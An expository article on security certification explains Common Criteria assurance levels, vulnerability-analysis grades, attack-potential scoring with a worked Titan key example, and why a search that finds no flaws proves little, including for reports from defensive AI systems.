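# Security certification and what it says about the absence of flaws

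## What a security certificate claims and why absence of flaws is hard to show

In security certification, an independent body examines a product and publishes a verdict on whether it meets a stated set of security requirements. Buyers use the verdict because they cannot inspect everything they buy. Three long-established forms are Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems; FIPS 140, a US government standard for the hardware and software that performs encryption; and the approval of avionics software, which runs on board aircraft. Buyers now face a similar problem with defensive AI output, meaning the patches, hardened code and "no vulnerabilities found" reports that AI systems produce.

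A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security property the product should keep. One working exploit, a program or procedure that uses the flaw to do so, proves that the vulnerability exists, but no comparable demonstration proves that a product has none. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine trying a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe a system failing, but no observation shows that it will not fail later. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record is consistent with the password being good, but also with it being bad and never attacked.

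Testers also have to know which property to test. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Markup, an image tool that Google shipped with Android in 2018. Its crop function marked part of a picture as removed but left the data in the file. Security researchers noticed only in 2023. A tester who checked only that cropped pictures looked right would have passed the crop function.

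Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers all inputs at once. However, it covers only the properties and the model of the machine that its writers chose. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Its developers proved that it keeps information confidential under a given policy. Four years later, Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in processor timing, broke the confidentiality guarantee. The proof contained no mistake, but its model of the machine left out timing.

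Böhme concludes that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable vulnerabilities, but supports this with a set of cases rather than measurements and gives no figure for "sufficiently large". The conclusion is hard to dispute for web browsers, because one person broke Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at a single Pwn2Own hacking contest. It seems much less obvious for a few hundred lines of careful code. Herley does not think the argument makes proofs worthless. A proof can show that a defense is sufficient against an attacker with stated limits, and if those limits are wrong, the first successful attack will reveal it.

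A patch written by a defensive AI system is easier to score than a report of "no vulnerabilities found." The scorer can test a patch by running the old exploit against the new code. If the exploit still works, the patch has failed. If the patch stops it, a variant may still reach the same flaw by another route, and the new code may have added a flaw of its own. The report gives the scorer nothing to rerun, and an AI system that searched for a week can submit the same one as a system that barely looked. Anyone may refute the report later by finding a vulnerability, but no event will ever confirm it. A score based only on the outcome can therefore fall over time but never rise, so the scorer has to judge the search itself.

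Because the absence of flaws is hard to show, certification bodies write a list of goals and check whether the product meets them, which people can observe. Herley finds that this substitution makes the claim testable, but a product that meets the list may still be unsafe, because an attacker can get in by a method the list's writers did not consider. The evidence can also favor only a longer list, since a new attack can justify a new requirement but no observation could show that an old one was unnecessary for security.

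### Vendor, laboratory and scheme

Common Criteria divides certification work among three parties. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process from experience as an evaluator in a US laboratory. The vendor writes the security target, a document stating what the product claims to do and under which assumptions, and prepares the evidence. An accredited laboratory, which the vendor usually chooses and pays, follows the vendor's instructions to set the product up in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings under examination. Its staff then run tests, look for vulnerabilities and record the reasons for every verdict in a technical report. The scheme, a public body working under published rules, reviews that report and issues the certificate. The security target and a shorter certification report become public, but the laboratory's technical report does not.

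A recent Italian case shows how the developer, laboratory and certifying agency divide the work. Everfox LLC developed Everfox Data Guard 4.0.0.2, a program that filters traffic between networks of different secrecy levels. CCLab, a laboratory in Debrecen, examined it between January and October 2025. Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, issued its *Rapporto di Certificazione* (2026) on January 23, 2026.

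The scheme mostly works from the laboratory's documents. In one certification report, the Swedish Common Criteria Evaluation and Certification Scheme says that its certifier monitored the evaluator by reviewing all successive versions of the evaluation reports. Reviewing the record of a search for flaws is a weaker check than searching again. The idea that outsiders should do the searching is much older than any of these bodies. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Ware (1970) asked for deliberate attempts to break into a system by competent people who neither belonged nor answered to the design group or the agency running it.

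### The form of the claim

A security certificate claims that a particular version of a product, in a particular configuration, met specified requirements when a particular laboratory examined it by a particular method, and that the certification scheme reviewed the work. This leaves a good deal uncovered. Patel states the Common Criteria version of the claim in nearly the same terms and warns that every word matters.

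- Features beyond the boundary of the target of evaluation, the part of the product that the laboratory examined. In March 2025 the Swedish firm Clavister announced a certificate for its "AI-powered" firewall software, cOS Core 15. Three months later Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target that defines the certificate's scope.
- Other settings. An operator who runs the product outside the evaluated configuration has a product to which the claim does not apply.
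- The next version, even if the vendor changed it only to repair a vulnerability.
- Whatever the vendor assumed about the surroundings. For Data Guard the assumptions include trustworthy administrators, a building with controlled access, and an underlying platform that authenticates administrators properly. That platform, a Linux operating system, lies outside the target of evaluation.
- Attackers stronger than the ones the laboratory considered. CCLab judged Data Guard resistant to "enhanced basic" attack potential, the second of four grades.

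The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale prints on the certificate that it applies only to the specific version in its evaluated configuration, and that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. The document later includes the sentence "The certification is not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist". Buyers have reason to take that literally. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have found ways to recover private keys from products certified at high assurance levels.

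The same Italian report also includes the statement "no exploitable vulnerability was found". The two sentences are consistent because the second gives the result of a search. How much it should reassure a buyer depends on how good the search was, and the public record has little detail about that. The developer planned five test cases, one of which was putting the product into its evaluated configuration. The evaluators added three, which checked that a disabled user cannot log in, that remote login is impossible until someone configures it, and that an administrator can add users in each role and change their passwords. They also looked through public listings of known vulnerabilities and studied the developer's documents for weaknesses worth attacking. The annex on testing doesn't give the hours spent or list the attacks they tried.

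### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Probability theory gives an exact answer to how far an empty-handed search should move a reader, if two numbers are known. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the product contains a vulnerability of the kind in question. Let d be the probability that the search would find the vulnerability if it were there. A search can come back with nothing in two ways. Either there was no vulnerability, which has probability 1 − q, or there was one and the search missed it, which has probability q(1 − d). Together these make 1 − qd. The share of that total in which a vulnerability is still present is

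q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q = 0.30 and d = 0.60, the numerator is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and the denominator is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The search therefore cuts the probability roughly in half, from 0.30 to about 0.15.

If q stays at 0.30 and only the quality of the search changes, the answer is 0.28 when d = 0.10, barely below the reader's starting estimate, and 0.04 when d = 0.90. The certificate would have the same wording in all three cases because it doesn't state d, which laboratories do not normally estimate. Readers who treat "no exploitable vulnerability was found" as strong evidence are assuming a high d, perhaps without noticing.

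The formula assumes that the search never reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist, which is reasonable when a finding has to come with a working exploit. The result stays high when q is high. At q = 0.95 and d = 0.60 it is 0.88, and at q = 1 it is 1 for any search that could miss a vulnerability. If Böhme is right about large systems, asking whether a browser has any vulnerability at all is close to useless, and a scorer does better with a narrower question, such as whether an outsider can corrupt memory through one particular component.

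A second search helps only to the extent that it can find what the first one missed. An independent search with d = 0.60 would lower the 0.15 to about 0.06, while running the same deterministic tool again on the same code would leave it at 0.15. Two AI systems trained on similar data presumably fall somewhere in between, but it is hard to say where without testing them.

People who look for sunken aircraft use this arithmetic. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009, and after two years of failed searches the French investigators commissioned a map of where the wreckage might still be. Stone, Keller and colleagues describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they combined the evidence about the crash with the record of the earlier searches to make the map, which guided the successful search in the third year. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*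 gives an illustration based on the later loss of flight MH370. If there is a 20% chance that the wreck is in an area, and the equipment would detect it there 80% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to just under 5%.

Sonar has one advantage over a code audit, because its operators can test it on objects whose position they already know. Another difficulty is that people may search less when they expect to find nothing, and this may also apply to machines. Fanshawe considers this problem in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, and it is serious in cancer screening, where most scans are clear. An evaluator who believes a product is sound may therefore have a lower d for that product.

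### Three schemes and their origin

The three schemes differ in what they examine and, more importantly for reading their verdicts, in what they guard against.

| Scheme | What is examined | Against what threat | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | An IT product, or the part of it inside the target of evaluation | Attackers up to a limited strength, under the assumptions in the security target | A laboratory, under a national scheme |
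| FIPS 140 | A cryptographic module: hardware or software that performs encryption, within a defined boundary | Exposure or alteration of keys and, at higher levels, physical tampering | A laboratory, whose report US and Canadian government agencies review |
| Avionics software approval | Software on board an aircraft, with the records of its development | Design and programming errors that could endanger the flight | The aviation authority or its delegates, from the manufacturer's evidence |

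A separate pair of equivalent documents, DO-356A in the United States and ED-203A in Europe, covers deliberate attacks on aircraft systems. SYSGO's *Why is Common Criteria security certification useful* counts 32 requirements on which these documents and Common Criteria fully or mostly agree. SYSGO sells an operating system to this market, so it has a commercial interest in that count.

Computer security certification began with a military problem of the late 1960s, when people with different security clearances started to share one machine. Ware's task force defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating a system's security controls, and wanted it done before use, after major changes and periodically in between. It also warned that verifying a large software system to be completely free of errors was "virtually impossible". In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner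 (2015) recounts what followed, partly from memory as a participant. In 1972 an Air Force panel proposed building systems around a component that would check every access to information and be small enough to analyze completely. The government first paid contractors to build such systems, then in the late 1970s turned to evaluating commercial products. The criteria, known as the Orange Book, were published in August 1983, with classes from D up to A1. European governments wrote their own criteria, ITSEC, so a vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic went through two evaluations until Common Criteria replaced both sets at the end of the 1990s. By then independent researchers were publishing vulnerabilities in commercial products, and by Lipner's account the evaluated products fared no better under attack than the rest. In 2014 the US scheme replaced broad evaluation of operating systems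 with tightly specified tests of particular features, because the security benefit of broad evaluation did not justify the cost.

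## Reading a Common Criteria certificate

A vendor announcing a Common Criteria certificate usually gives the product's name and a level such as EAL4. Most of what a buyer needs is in four public documents, best read in this order: the certificate, the security target, the protection profile and the certification report. Windows 2000 is useful to practice on because its documents are public and people argued about what they meant. Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). In an interview on Microsoft's news site, Mike Nash, the head of its security business, called the result "the highest level of security evaluation" that any operating system had achieved.

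### Four documents for one product

The certificate identifies the exact versions of the product it covers. On its page *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, Microsoft lists three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, hotfix 326886. The certificate did not cover later patches. The level was "EAL4, augmented with ALC_FLR.3". "Augmented" means that the vendor met requirements beyond those in EAL4. ALC_FLR.3 covers the vendor's procedures for correcting flaws, not the number of flaws in the product. Vendors often shorten such a line to "EAL4+", so the buyer has to look up which requirements were added.

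The security target needs the closest reading. According to *Developer intro to CC* (2024) by atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, the developer and evaluator use it to agree on the exact security properties, scope and configurations for which the evaluation is valid. A buyer should look first for the boundary of the target of evaluation. In Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), the boundary includes the operating system, its management tools and eight named models of Compaq and Dell computer, but excludes e-mail services, certificate authority services, web-based applications and firewall functions. A company that bought Windows 2000 to run a mail server therefore had a certificate that covered the operating system but not the mail service.

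Next come the assumptions, which have labels so that other parts of the document can refer to them. Four of those for Windows 2000 matter most:

- A.PEER: every other system with which Windows communicates is under the same management and follows the same security policy.
- A.COOP: authorized users cooperate, in a benign environment.
- A.NO_EVIL_ADM: administrators are not careless, willfully negligent or hostile, and they follow the documentation.
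- A.CONNECT: all connections to peripheral devices are inside premises with controlled access.

The certificate is a claim that the product counters the threats on the vendor's list if all the assumptions hold. An ordinary internet connection makes the assumption A.PEER false. A Windows 2000 server on the internet might still have resisted attack, but the certificate was not evidence that it would.

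A buyer can also look for security functions that the vendor has left to the environment, usually listed under a heading such as "security objectives for the operational environment". In Patel's example, a vendor declares that a company directory will authenticate users. Authentication then becomes an assumption, and the laboratory doesn't examine it. Each transfer may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. The buyer can go down the list and ask who in their own organization will do each job. They can also check the revision history. Patel found one published security target whose vendor had enlarged the boundary to satisfy the certifier, and another whose vendor had removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one.

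A protection profile lets a buyer judge whether the vendor chose sensible security requirements, because the vendor normally doesn't write the profile alone. Without a profile, the buyer has only the vendor's own choice of requirements. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises system architects to match their needs to existing profiles. Windows 2000 conformed to the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency issued in October 1999. That profile was intended for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It explicitly excluded circumstances that call for protection against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. Profiles were optional at the time, and *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) notes that they had not caught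 on as their promoters probably expected.

The certification report describes what the laboratory did and how the scheme settled disputes. The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), calls it a validation report. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), evaluators at the contractor SAIC installed Windows in five configurations and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each. They ran each manual test on only one configuration, and wrote their own tests where they thought Microsoft's covered too little. The chapter on testing doesn't describe any attempt to break into the system. The title page of the security target lists SAIC as having prepared it for Microsoft, so the same company wrote the security claims and evaluated them, though perhaps with different staff.

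The appendix to the validation report is easy to skip and probably the most instructive part. Microsoft's security target lacked two requirements of the profile, and NIAP accepted the claim of conformance anyway:

- The profile called for two ways of selecting audit records: choosing beforehand which events to record, and searching the records afterwards. Windows offered only the search. NIAP decided that the profile's authors had meant "either/or" and that the Common Criteria format had given them no way to write it.
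- The profile also called for tests of the underlying machine. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this applied only when the hardware lay outside the boundary, and Microsoft had put it inside. NIAP agreed after considerable discussion.

Both decisions are defensible, but the one about hardware is odd because widening the boundary removed a requirement, even though a wider boundary sounds like a stronger claim. A buyer who read only the word "conformant" would not have known about either decision.

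The documents also differ on how far to trust users. Microsoft assumed cooperative users, while NIAP wrote that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls, even in "a relatively benign environment". When descriptions differ, the buyer should go by the security target, because the laboratory evaluates the product against it.

### Shapiro's objection

The best-known criticism of the Windows certificate is *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University. It puts the profile's conditions into plain English: don't connect the computer to the internet, don't run e-mail, and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely. A.PEER supports the advice about the internet, and the boundary supports the advice about e-mail. The advice about software takes more interpretation, because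 it comes from the profile's statement that the requirements do not fully address "malicious system development", which Shapiro takes to include any program that arrives with a virus.

Shapiro also wrote that a rigorous government certification now confirmed that Windows security was hopelessly inadequate. This goes too far, because passing a weak set of requirements is no evidence that a product would fail a stronger set it wasn't tested against. Shapiro conceded that the profile was the most complete then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-like systems were no better in this respect. He was also developing a competing system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 eventually.

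His most useful example is a program that paints the screen red. A laboratory could confirm at EAL4 that it does so very reliably, but the program would still be useless to someone who needs a black screen. The security target and the protection profile set out what the product should do, and the level describes how thoroughly somebody checked that it does.

### What the seven levels grade

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly a product was examined, not how secure it is. If two laboratories evaluated the same program against the same security target, one at EAL2 and the other at EAL4, the code would contain the same vulnerabilities in both cases unless the vendor fixed some during the evaluation. A higher level should raise d, the probability in the earlier formula that the search finds an existing vulnerability, but the standard does not specify by how much.

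The table follows Common Criteria (2022), known as CC:2022. Each row lists what that level adds to the one before it. Attackers appear in order of attack potential: basic, enhanced basic, moderate and high.

| Level and official name | Design evidence | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the security functions and interfaces | Laboratory tests the product against that description | Search of public sources, some penetration testing |
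| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design and security architecture | Developer supplies tests; laboratory repeats a sample and adds its own | Analysis of the design documents; basic attacker |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller design and interface description | Developer shows that the tests cover the interfaces and basic design | No change |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete interface description, design by module, source code | No change | Analysis also uses the source code; enhanced basic attacker |
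| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal descriptions; well-structured internals | Tests reach the level of modules | Moderate attacker |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; complete mapping to the code; minimal complexity | Stricter analysis of what the tests cover | High attacker |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Some formal specification; formal high-level design | Tests reach the level of the code; laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | No change |

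A higher level does not raise every requirement. The laboratory considers an equally strong attacker at EAL2 and EAL3, and again at EAL6 and EAL7, and the testing requirements are the same at EAL3 and EAL4. The level mainly grades the examination, but the upper levels also place requirements on the product's design. From EAL5 the developer has to structure the security functions well, and from EAL6 also has to keep them as simple as possible. Both requirements plausibly prevent some flaws, whatever the laboratory finds.

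Many commercial products stop at EAL4 because of cost. The standard describes it as the highest level at which adapting an existing product line is likely to be affordable. Above EAL4, the developer more or less has to design the product for the evaluation from the start.

Shapiro underrated EAL4 when he wrote that the evaluators need not examine the software at all. jim (2002), a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, posted the official description of EAL4 at the time, which included analysis of "a subset of the implementation". Under CC:2022, the developer must make the source code for all the security functions available, but the laboratory still analyzes a subset and can miss a vulnerability in the rest. Shapiro was right that the process doesn't measure the software's quality, for example by estimating how many defects remain.

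Vendors can also add individual requirements to a level, but they can't remove any. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025), a list from a European certification body, includes NXP chips at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. AVA_VAN is the requirement for vulnerability analysis, and grade 5 normally comes with EAL6 and EAL7. The laboratory therefore considered the strongest class of attacker while working from EAL4 design evidence. The EAL alone would badly understate how thoroughly the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities, so a buyer who worries about skilled attackers should look at the AVA_VAN grade first.

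### What the formal parts leave unproved

The phrase "formally verified" in EAL7's official name applies to the design, although people sometimes take EAL7 to mean that somebody has proved the product correct. A formal description uses mathematical logic, so that a person or a program can prove statements about it. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a state diagram.

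At EAL6 the developer writes a formal model of selected security policies, for example that no application on a smart card may read another's memory. The specification and the design remain semi-formal. At EAL7 the developer adds some formal specification and a formal description of the high-level design, and shows formally that the two correspond. The more detailed modular design is still semi-formal. The developer maps it to the source code, and testers check the code by running it. Neither level requires proof that the code does what the design describes.

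Suppose the smart card's design includes a check that an application reads only addresses below its limit. The programmer writes "less than or equal to" where the design has "less than", so each application can read one byte that belongs to its neighbor. The proofs about the model and the design remain valid and would not expose the mistake. A test at exactly that address would, and a careful reader of the code might. The developers of seL4 also proved that their code matches the design, which EAL7 does not require.

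The formal work can uncover contradictions in a security policy before anyone writes code, and testing is poor at finding those. It also forces the developer to keep the product small. The Common Criteria standard describes EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function that people can analyze formally in depth. In 2019 the French cybersecurity agency certified ProvenCore, a small secure operating system, at this level. A buyer should ask which policies the developer modeled and at what level of design the proofs stop.

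### Exact conformance in the United States

The US scheme no longer uses EALs. It now evaluates every product in a category against the same protection profile, under a rule called exact conformance. Under the older rule of strict conformance, a vendor had to meet everything in the profile and could claim more. Under exact conformance, the vendor must still meet everything but cannot add claims, and may make choices only where the profile offers them. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with 18 certification experts, gives the profile for web browsers as an example. That profile includes requirements for handling cookies securely, deleting browser data and isolating the process that displays pages.

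A shared profile mainly makes products easier to compare. Two firewalls certified against the same profile have met the same requirements, whereas two firewalls at EAL4 may have very different security targets. The tests are also more specific. Ferreira and colleagues quote the general standard's instruction to determine whether a design is "an accurate and complete instantiation" of the requirements, and they note how much room this leaves for interpretation. Patel describes a typical test under a US profile, in which the evaluator offers the product one encryption algorithm at a time and compares what it accepts with what the vendor claimed. Two evaluators are much more likely to agree on the result of this test.

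The vendor also can no longer choose claims that are easy to meet. If the profile requires an appliance to store audit records locally and the appliance has nowhere to put them, the vendor has to change the product or give up on certifying it against that profile.

However, a vendor with unusually strong protection can't have the laboratory examine it as part of the claim. The vendor also can't add AVA_VAN.5, because the standard forbids augmenting an EAL in a security target that claims exact conformance. A new kind of product has to wait until somebody writes a profile for it. More seriously, Herley's objection to lists of requirements is stronger here, because everyone knows the tests in advance. The US approach seems better for checking that ordinary features work as the vendor claims. For a product that must resist skilled attackers, an evaluation with a high AVA_VAN grade is more informative,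 provided the laboratory is good.

CC:2022 brought exact conformance into the international standard and expanded the standard from three parts in the previous version, CC 3.1, to five. One new part gives a framework for writing specific evaluation methods, and the other collects packages of requirements, including the seven EALs. Buyers will see certificates under both versions for some years. Under the schedule in atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), schemes stopped accepting most new CC 3.1 evaluations after June 30, 2024. They accept CC 3.1 evaluations with exact conformance until December 31, 2026, and CC:2022 evaluations against old profiles until December 31, 2027.

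CCUF (2026), the forum for Common Criteria users, reported in March that its members had significant difficulty moving profiles to the new version. In April, ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part of the international standard that contains the EALs. Judging by the final draft (ISO, 2025), the new edition keeps the seven levels and mostly updates terminology and corrects mistakes.

### The European scheme

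The European Union has kept the EALs and added a simpler label. Its voluntary scheme, EUCC, rates certificates "substantial" for AVA_VAN grades 1 and 2 and "high" for grades 3 to 5. According to k-candidate's (2025) notes on the scheme, a certificate is valid for five years. Private certification bodies need accreditation to issue certificates at the "substantial" level. To issue them at the "high" level, both private and public bodies also need an authorization, and their peers assess them every five years.

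The "high" label covers a wide range of attacker strengths. Its lowest grade, AVA_VAN.3, involves only an enhanced basic attacker, as in the Data Guard evaluation, yet the NXP chips, which the laboratory examined against the strongest attackers, have the same label. "Substantial" is narrower. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes a certificate at that level for Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1, at EAL2 with AVA_VAN.2. The label is useful for a procurement rule that sets a minimum, but a buyer choosing between two "high" products still has to find the AVA_VAN grade.

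Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The agency's official register, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, listed 112 in July 2026. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the EU's older national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, which leaves EUCC as the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition across the Union. The version of the regulation that the European Commission (2025) consolidated in January 2025 still allows new certificates under the older standard, CC 3.1, until the end of 2027.

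EUCC gives vendors one certificate that is valid throughout the EU. Buyers keep a system in which laboratories can look for attacks that no profile lists. But they cannot compare products as easily as under the US model, because vendors may still write a security target that does not exactly copy a profile. EUCC also adds duties for vendors after somebody finds a flaw.

Recognition outside the EU depends on the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has more than thirty member countries. Some accept certificates but do not issue them. Cyprus joined on those terms in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Since 2014, members have had to recognize one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or where the product conforms to a profile that several countries wrote together. A foreign government that accepts an EAL4 chip's certificate under this arrangement is therefore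 committed to only the EAL2 part of the evaluation. A buyer there who relies on the AVA_VAN.5 result is trusting the European laboratory and certification body directly.

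## Rating how hard a product is to attack

AVA_VAN, the requirement for vulnerability analysis, is the closest thing in Common Criteria to a score for the absence of flaws. The evaluator tries to break the product, works out how hard each successful attack was, and fails the product if any attack was easier than its AVA_VAN grade, from 1 to 5, allows.

### What the evaluator does at each grade

The evaluators' manual that accompanies the standard, also published by Common Criteria (2022), gives the steps.

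| Grade | Where the evaluator looks for flaws | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the design documents and the description of how the product protects itself | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also a sample of the source code | Enhanced basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | All the evidence, by a method set out in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

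The evaluator starts with public sources such as security forums and research papers. At the two lowest grades, the evaluator concentrates on reports about the product itself, and from AVA_VAN.3 upward also looks at the technologies it uses.

From AVA_VAN.2 upward, the evaluator also reads the developer's documents and lists suspected flaws, such as mishandling of malformed input or a memory error that could break the separation between two processes. The evaluator ranks these by how likely they are to exist, how hard they would be to exploit and how much control they would give an attacker. The evaluator then follows that ranking in penetration tests, which are real attempts to break in, and records each test in enough detail for somebody else to repeat it.

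The evaluator may set aside a suspected flaw if the product's surroundings would block the attack. If the security target assumes a locked room, for example, the evaluator doesn't have to test whether a visitor could tamper with the hardware. The vendor's assumptions therefore limit the search for flaws as well as the security claim.

A product can also pass with a flaw that the laboratory knows about. If exploiting the flaw takes a stronger attacker than the grade covers, the evaluator lists it as a "residual vulnerability" in the unpublished technical report. Such lists are probably short. FMV, the defense agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, notes that evaluators will typically not recognize flaws that need a very high attack potential, so it asks them to report only flaws one category above the grade.

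### How the points work

Evaluators of smartcards and similar chips calculate attack potential with the tables in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA published this version for information before the European Commission had adopted it. It is based on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), and the time and expertise tables in the two documents match.

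Every attack gets two sets of points. One is for finding the attack and showing that it works, which ENISA calls identification. The other is for repeating it on another copy of the product, called exploitation. The evaluator assumes that a different person repeats the attack, with full instructions from whoever found it. This is deliberately pessimistic, since rival criminals may not share their methods. The split matters to buyers because an attack that took a year to find can become easy to repeat once somebody publishes a script.

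| Elapsed time | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months | 6 | 10 |

The last row is an exception for cases where the evaluator can calculate from measurements how long the full attack would take. Time counts for more when an attacker repeats an attack, perhaps because they have to spend it again on every victim.

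The other factors work in the same way. Each pair of numbers gives the points for finding and then for repeating.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
| Copies of the product needed | Under 10: 0/0, under 30: 1/2, under 100: 2/4, over 100: 3/6 |
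| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialized 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Special samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (finding only) |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can adapt one or invent a new one. Special samples are copies of the chip on which the evaluator can switch off protections or choose the secret key. They save time, but a real attacker would have to steal or buy one. The evaluator therefore scores the attack with and without special samples and normally uses the lower total.

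An attack can also be rated "not practical" because of the time, confidential knowledge, number of copies or samples with known secrets it would need, which puts it in the highest band regardless of its other points. Whether the time needed is practical depends on how people use the product. A method that takes a week to extract a card's key is useless if the bank disables lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be useful if the whole system shares the key.

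The evaluator adds the two sets of points and looks up the total. The last column combines ENISA's bands with the attacker that each AVA_VAN grade assumes.

| Points for the easiest attack found | The product resists attackers up to | Highest grade it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
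| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

### A worked rating: the Titan security key

Google's Titan key is a small device that people use alongside a password to log in. It contains a private key, d, and uses it to sign a challenge from the website. For each signature the chip picks a new secret number, k, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod q

Here h comes from the message, r comes from k, and q is a public constant. Someone who requests signatures knows h, r and s, so they can solve for d if they learn k for one signature.

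In *A Side Journey to Titan*, Lomne and Roche (2021) obtained part of k by recording the chip's electromagnetic radiation while it signed. They worked out the method on a smartcard costing about €20, which had a very similar chip and let them choose the key. On the Titan they recorded 6,000 signatures and kept 156 in which at least five consecutive bits of k appeared to be zero. They then ran a calculation on random groups of 80 until one group produced the private key. A real attacker would also need the victim's password and would have to take the device for several hours unnoticed.

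The researchers rated the attack themselves under an earlier edition of the rules, so their rating is an illustration rather than a certification body's decision. The points are the same under ENISA's 2025 tables. The time for repeating the attack comes from a talk of the same name by Roche, Lomne and colleagues (2021), who give about six hours for recording, six for processing and half an hour for the final search.

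| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 | 3 | More than four months to find, about 12.5 hours to repeat |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 | Experts in several fields to find it, one expert to repeat it |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | No confidential information |
| Copies needed | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | Setup for measuring radiation, counted as specialized |
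| Special samples | 0 | – | None from the manufacturer |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 27 points |

At 27 points, the chip resists attackers with moderate attack potential but not those with high attack potential, so it could pass AVA_VAN.4 but would fail AVA_VAN.5. The certificates for the affected chips were no longer in force, so no product lost its certificate because of the attack.

The equipment rating is open to dispute. ENISA tells evaluators to rate each item mainly by its price. Items up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialized, and anything above that is bespoke. The entire Titan setup cost about €10,000, including the computer, so each item was presumably standard. Rating them that way removes four points and leaves 23, which is only enhanced basic, so the chip would also fail AVA_VAN.4. However, ENISA gives workstations for recording electromagnetic signals as an example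 of specialized equipment, which supports the original 27.

A vendor could even argue that the equipment was bespoke. ENISA uses that rating when an attack needs clearly different kinds of specialized test bench, and the researchers exposed the chip with acid in a university clean room before measuring it. A bespoke rating would bring the total to 31, enough for the product to pass AVA_VAN.5. The argument seems weak because ENISA gives no points for removing a simple package with chemicals. Still, the same attack can fall in any of three bands depending on how its equipment is rated.

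Other choices matter less here. An evaluator who did not accept the exceptional row for time would get 26, and one who counted the €20 smartcard as a substitute for a special sample might add two points and get 29, but both totals are still moderate. In a real evaluation, the developer can challenge the laboratory's calculation, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

### What three months of testing supports

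Even at the top grade, AVA_VAN.5, ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take only about three person-months, once the evaluator has finished the vulnerability analysis on paper. It expects one to three person-months for a product built on an already certified chip. A laboratory can depart from these figures if it explains why.

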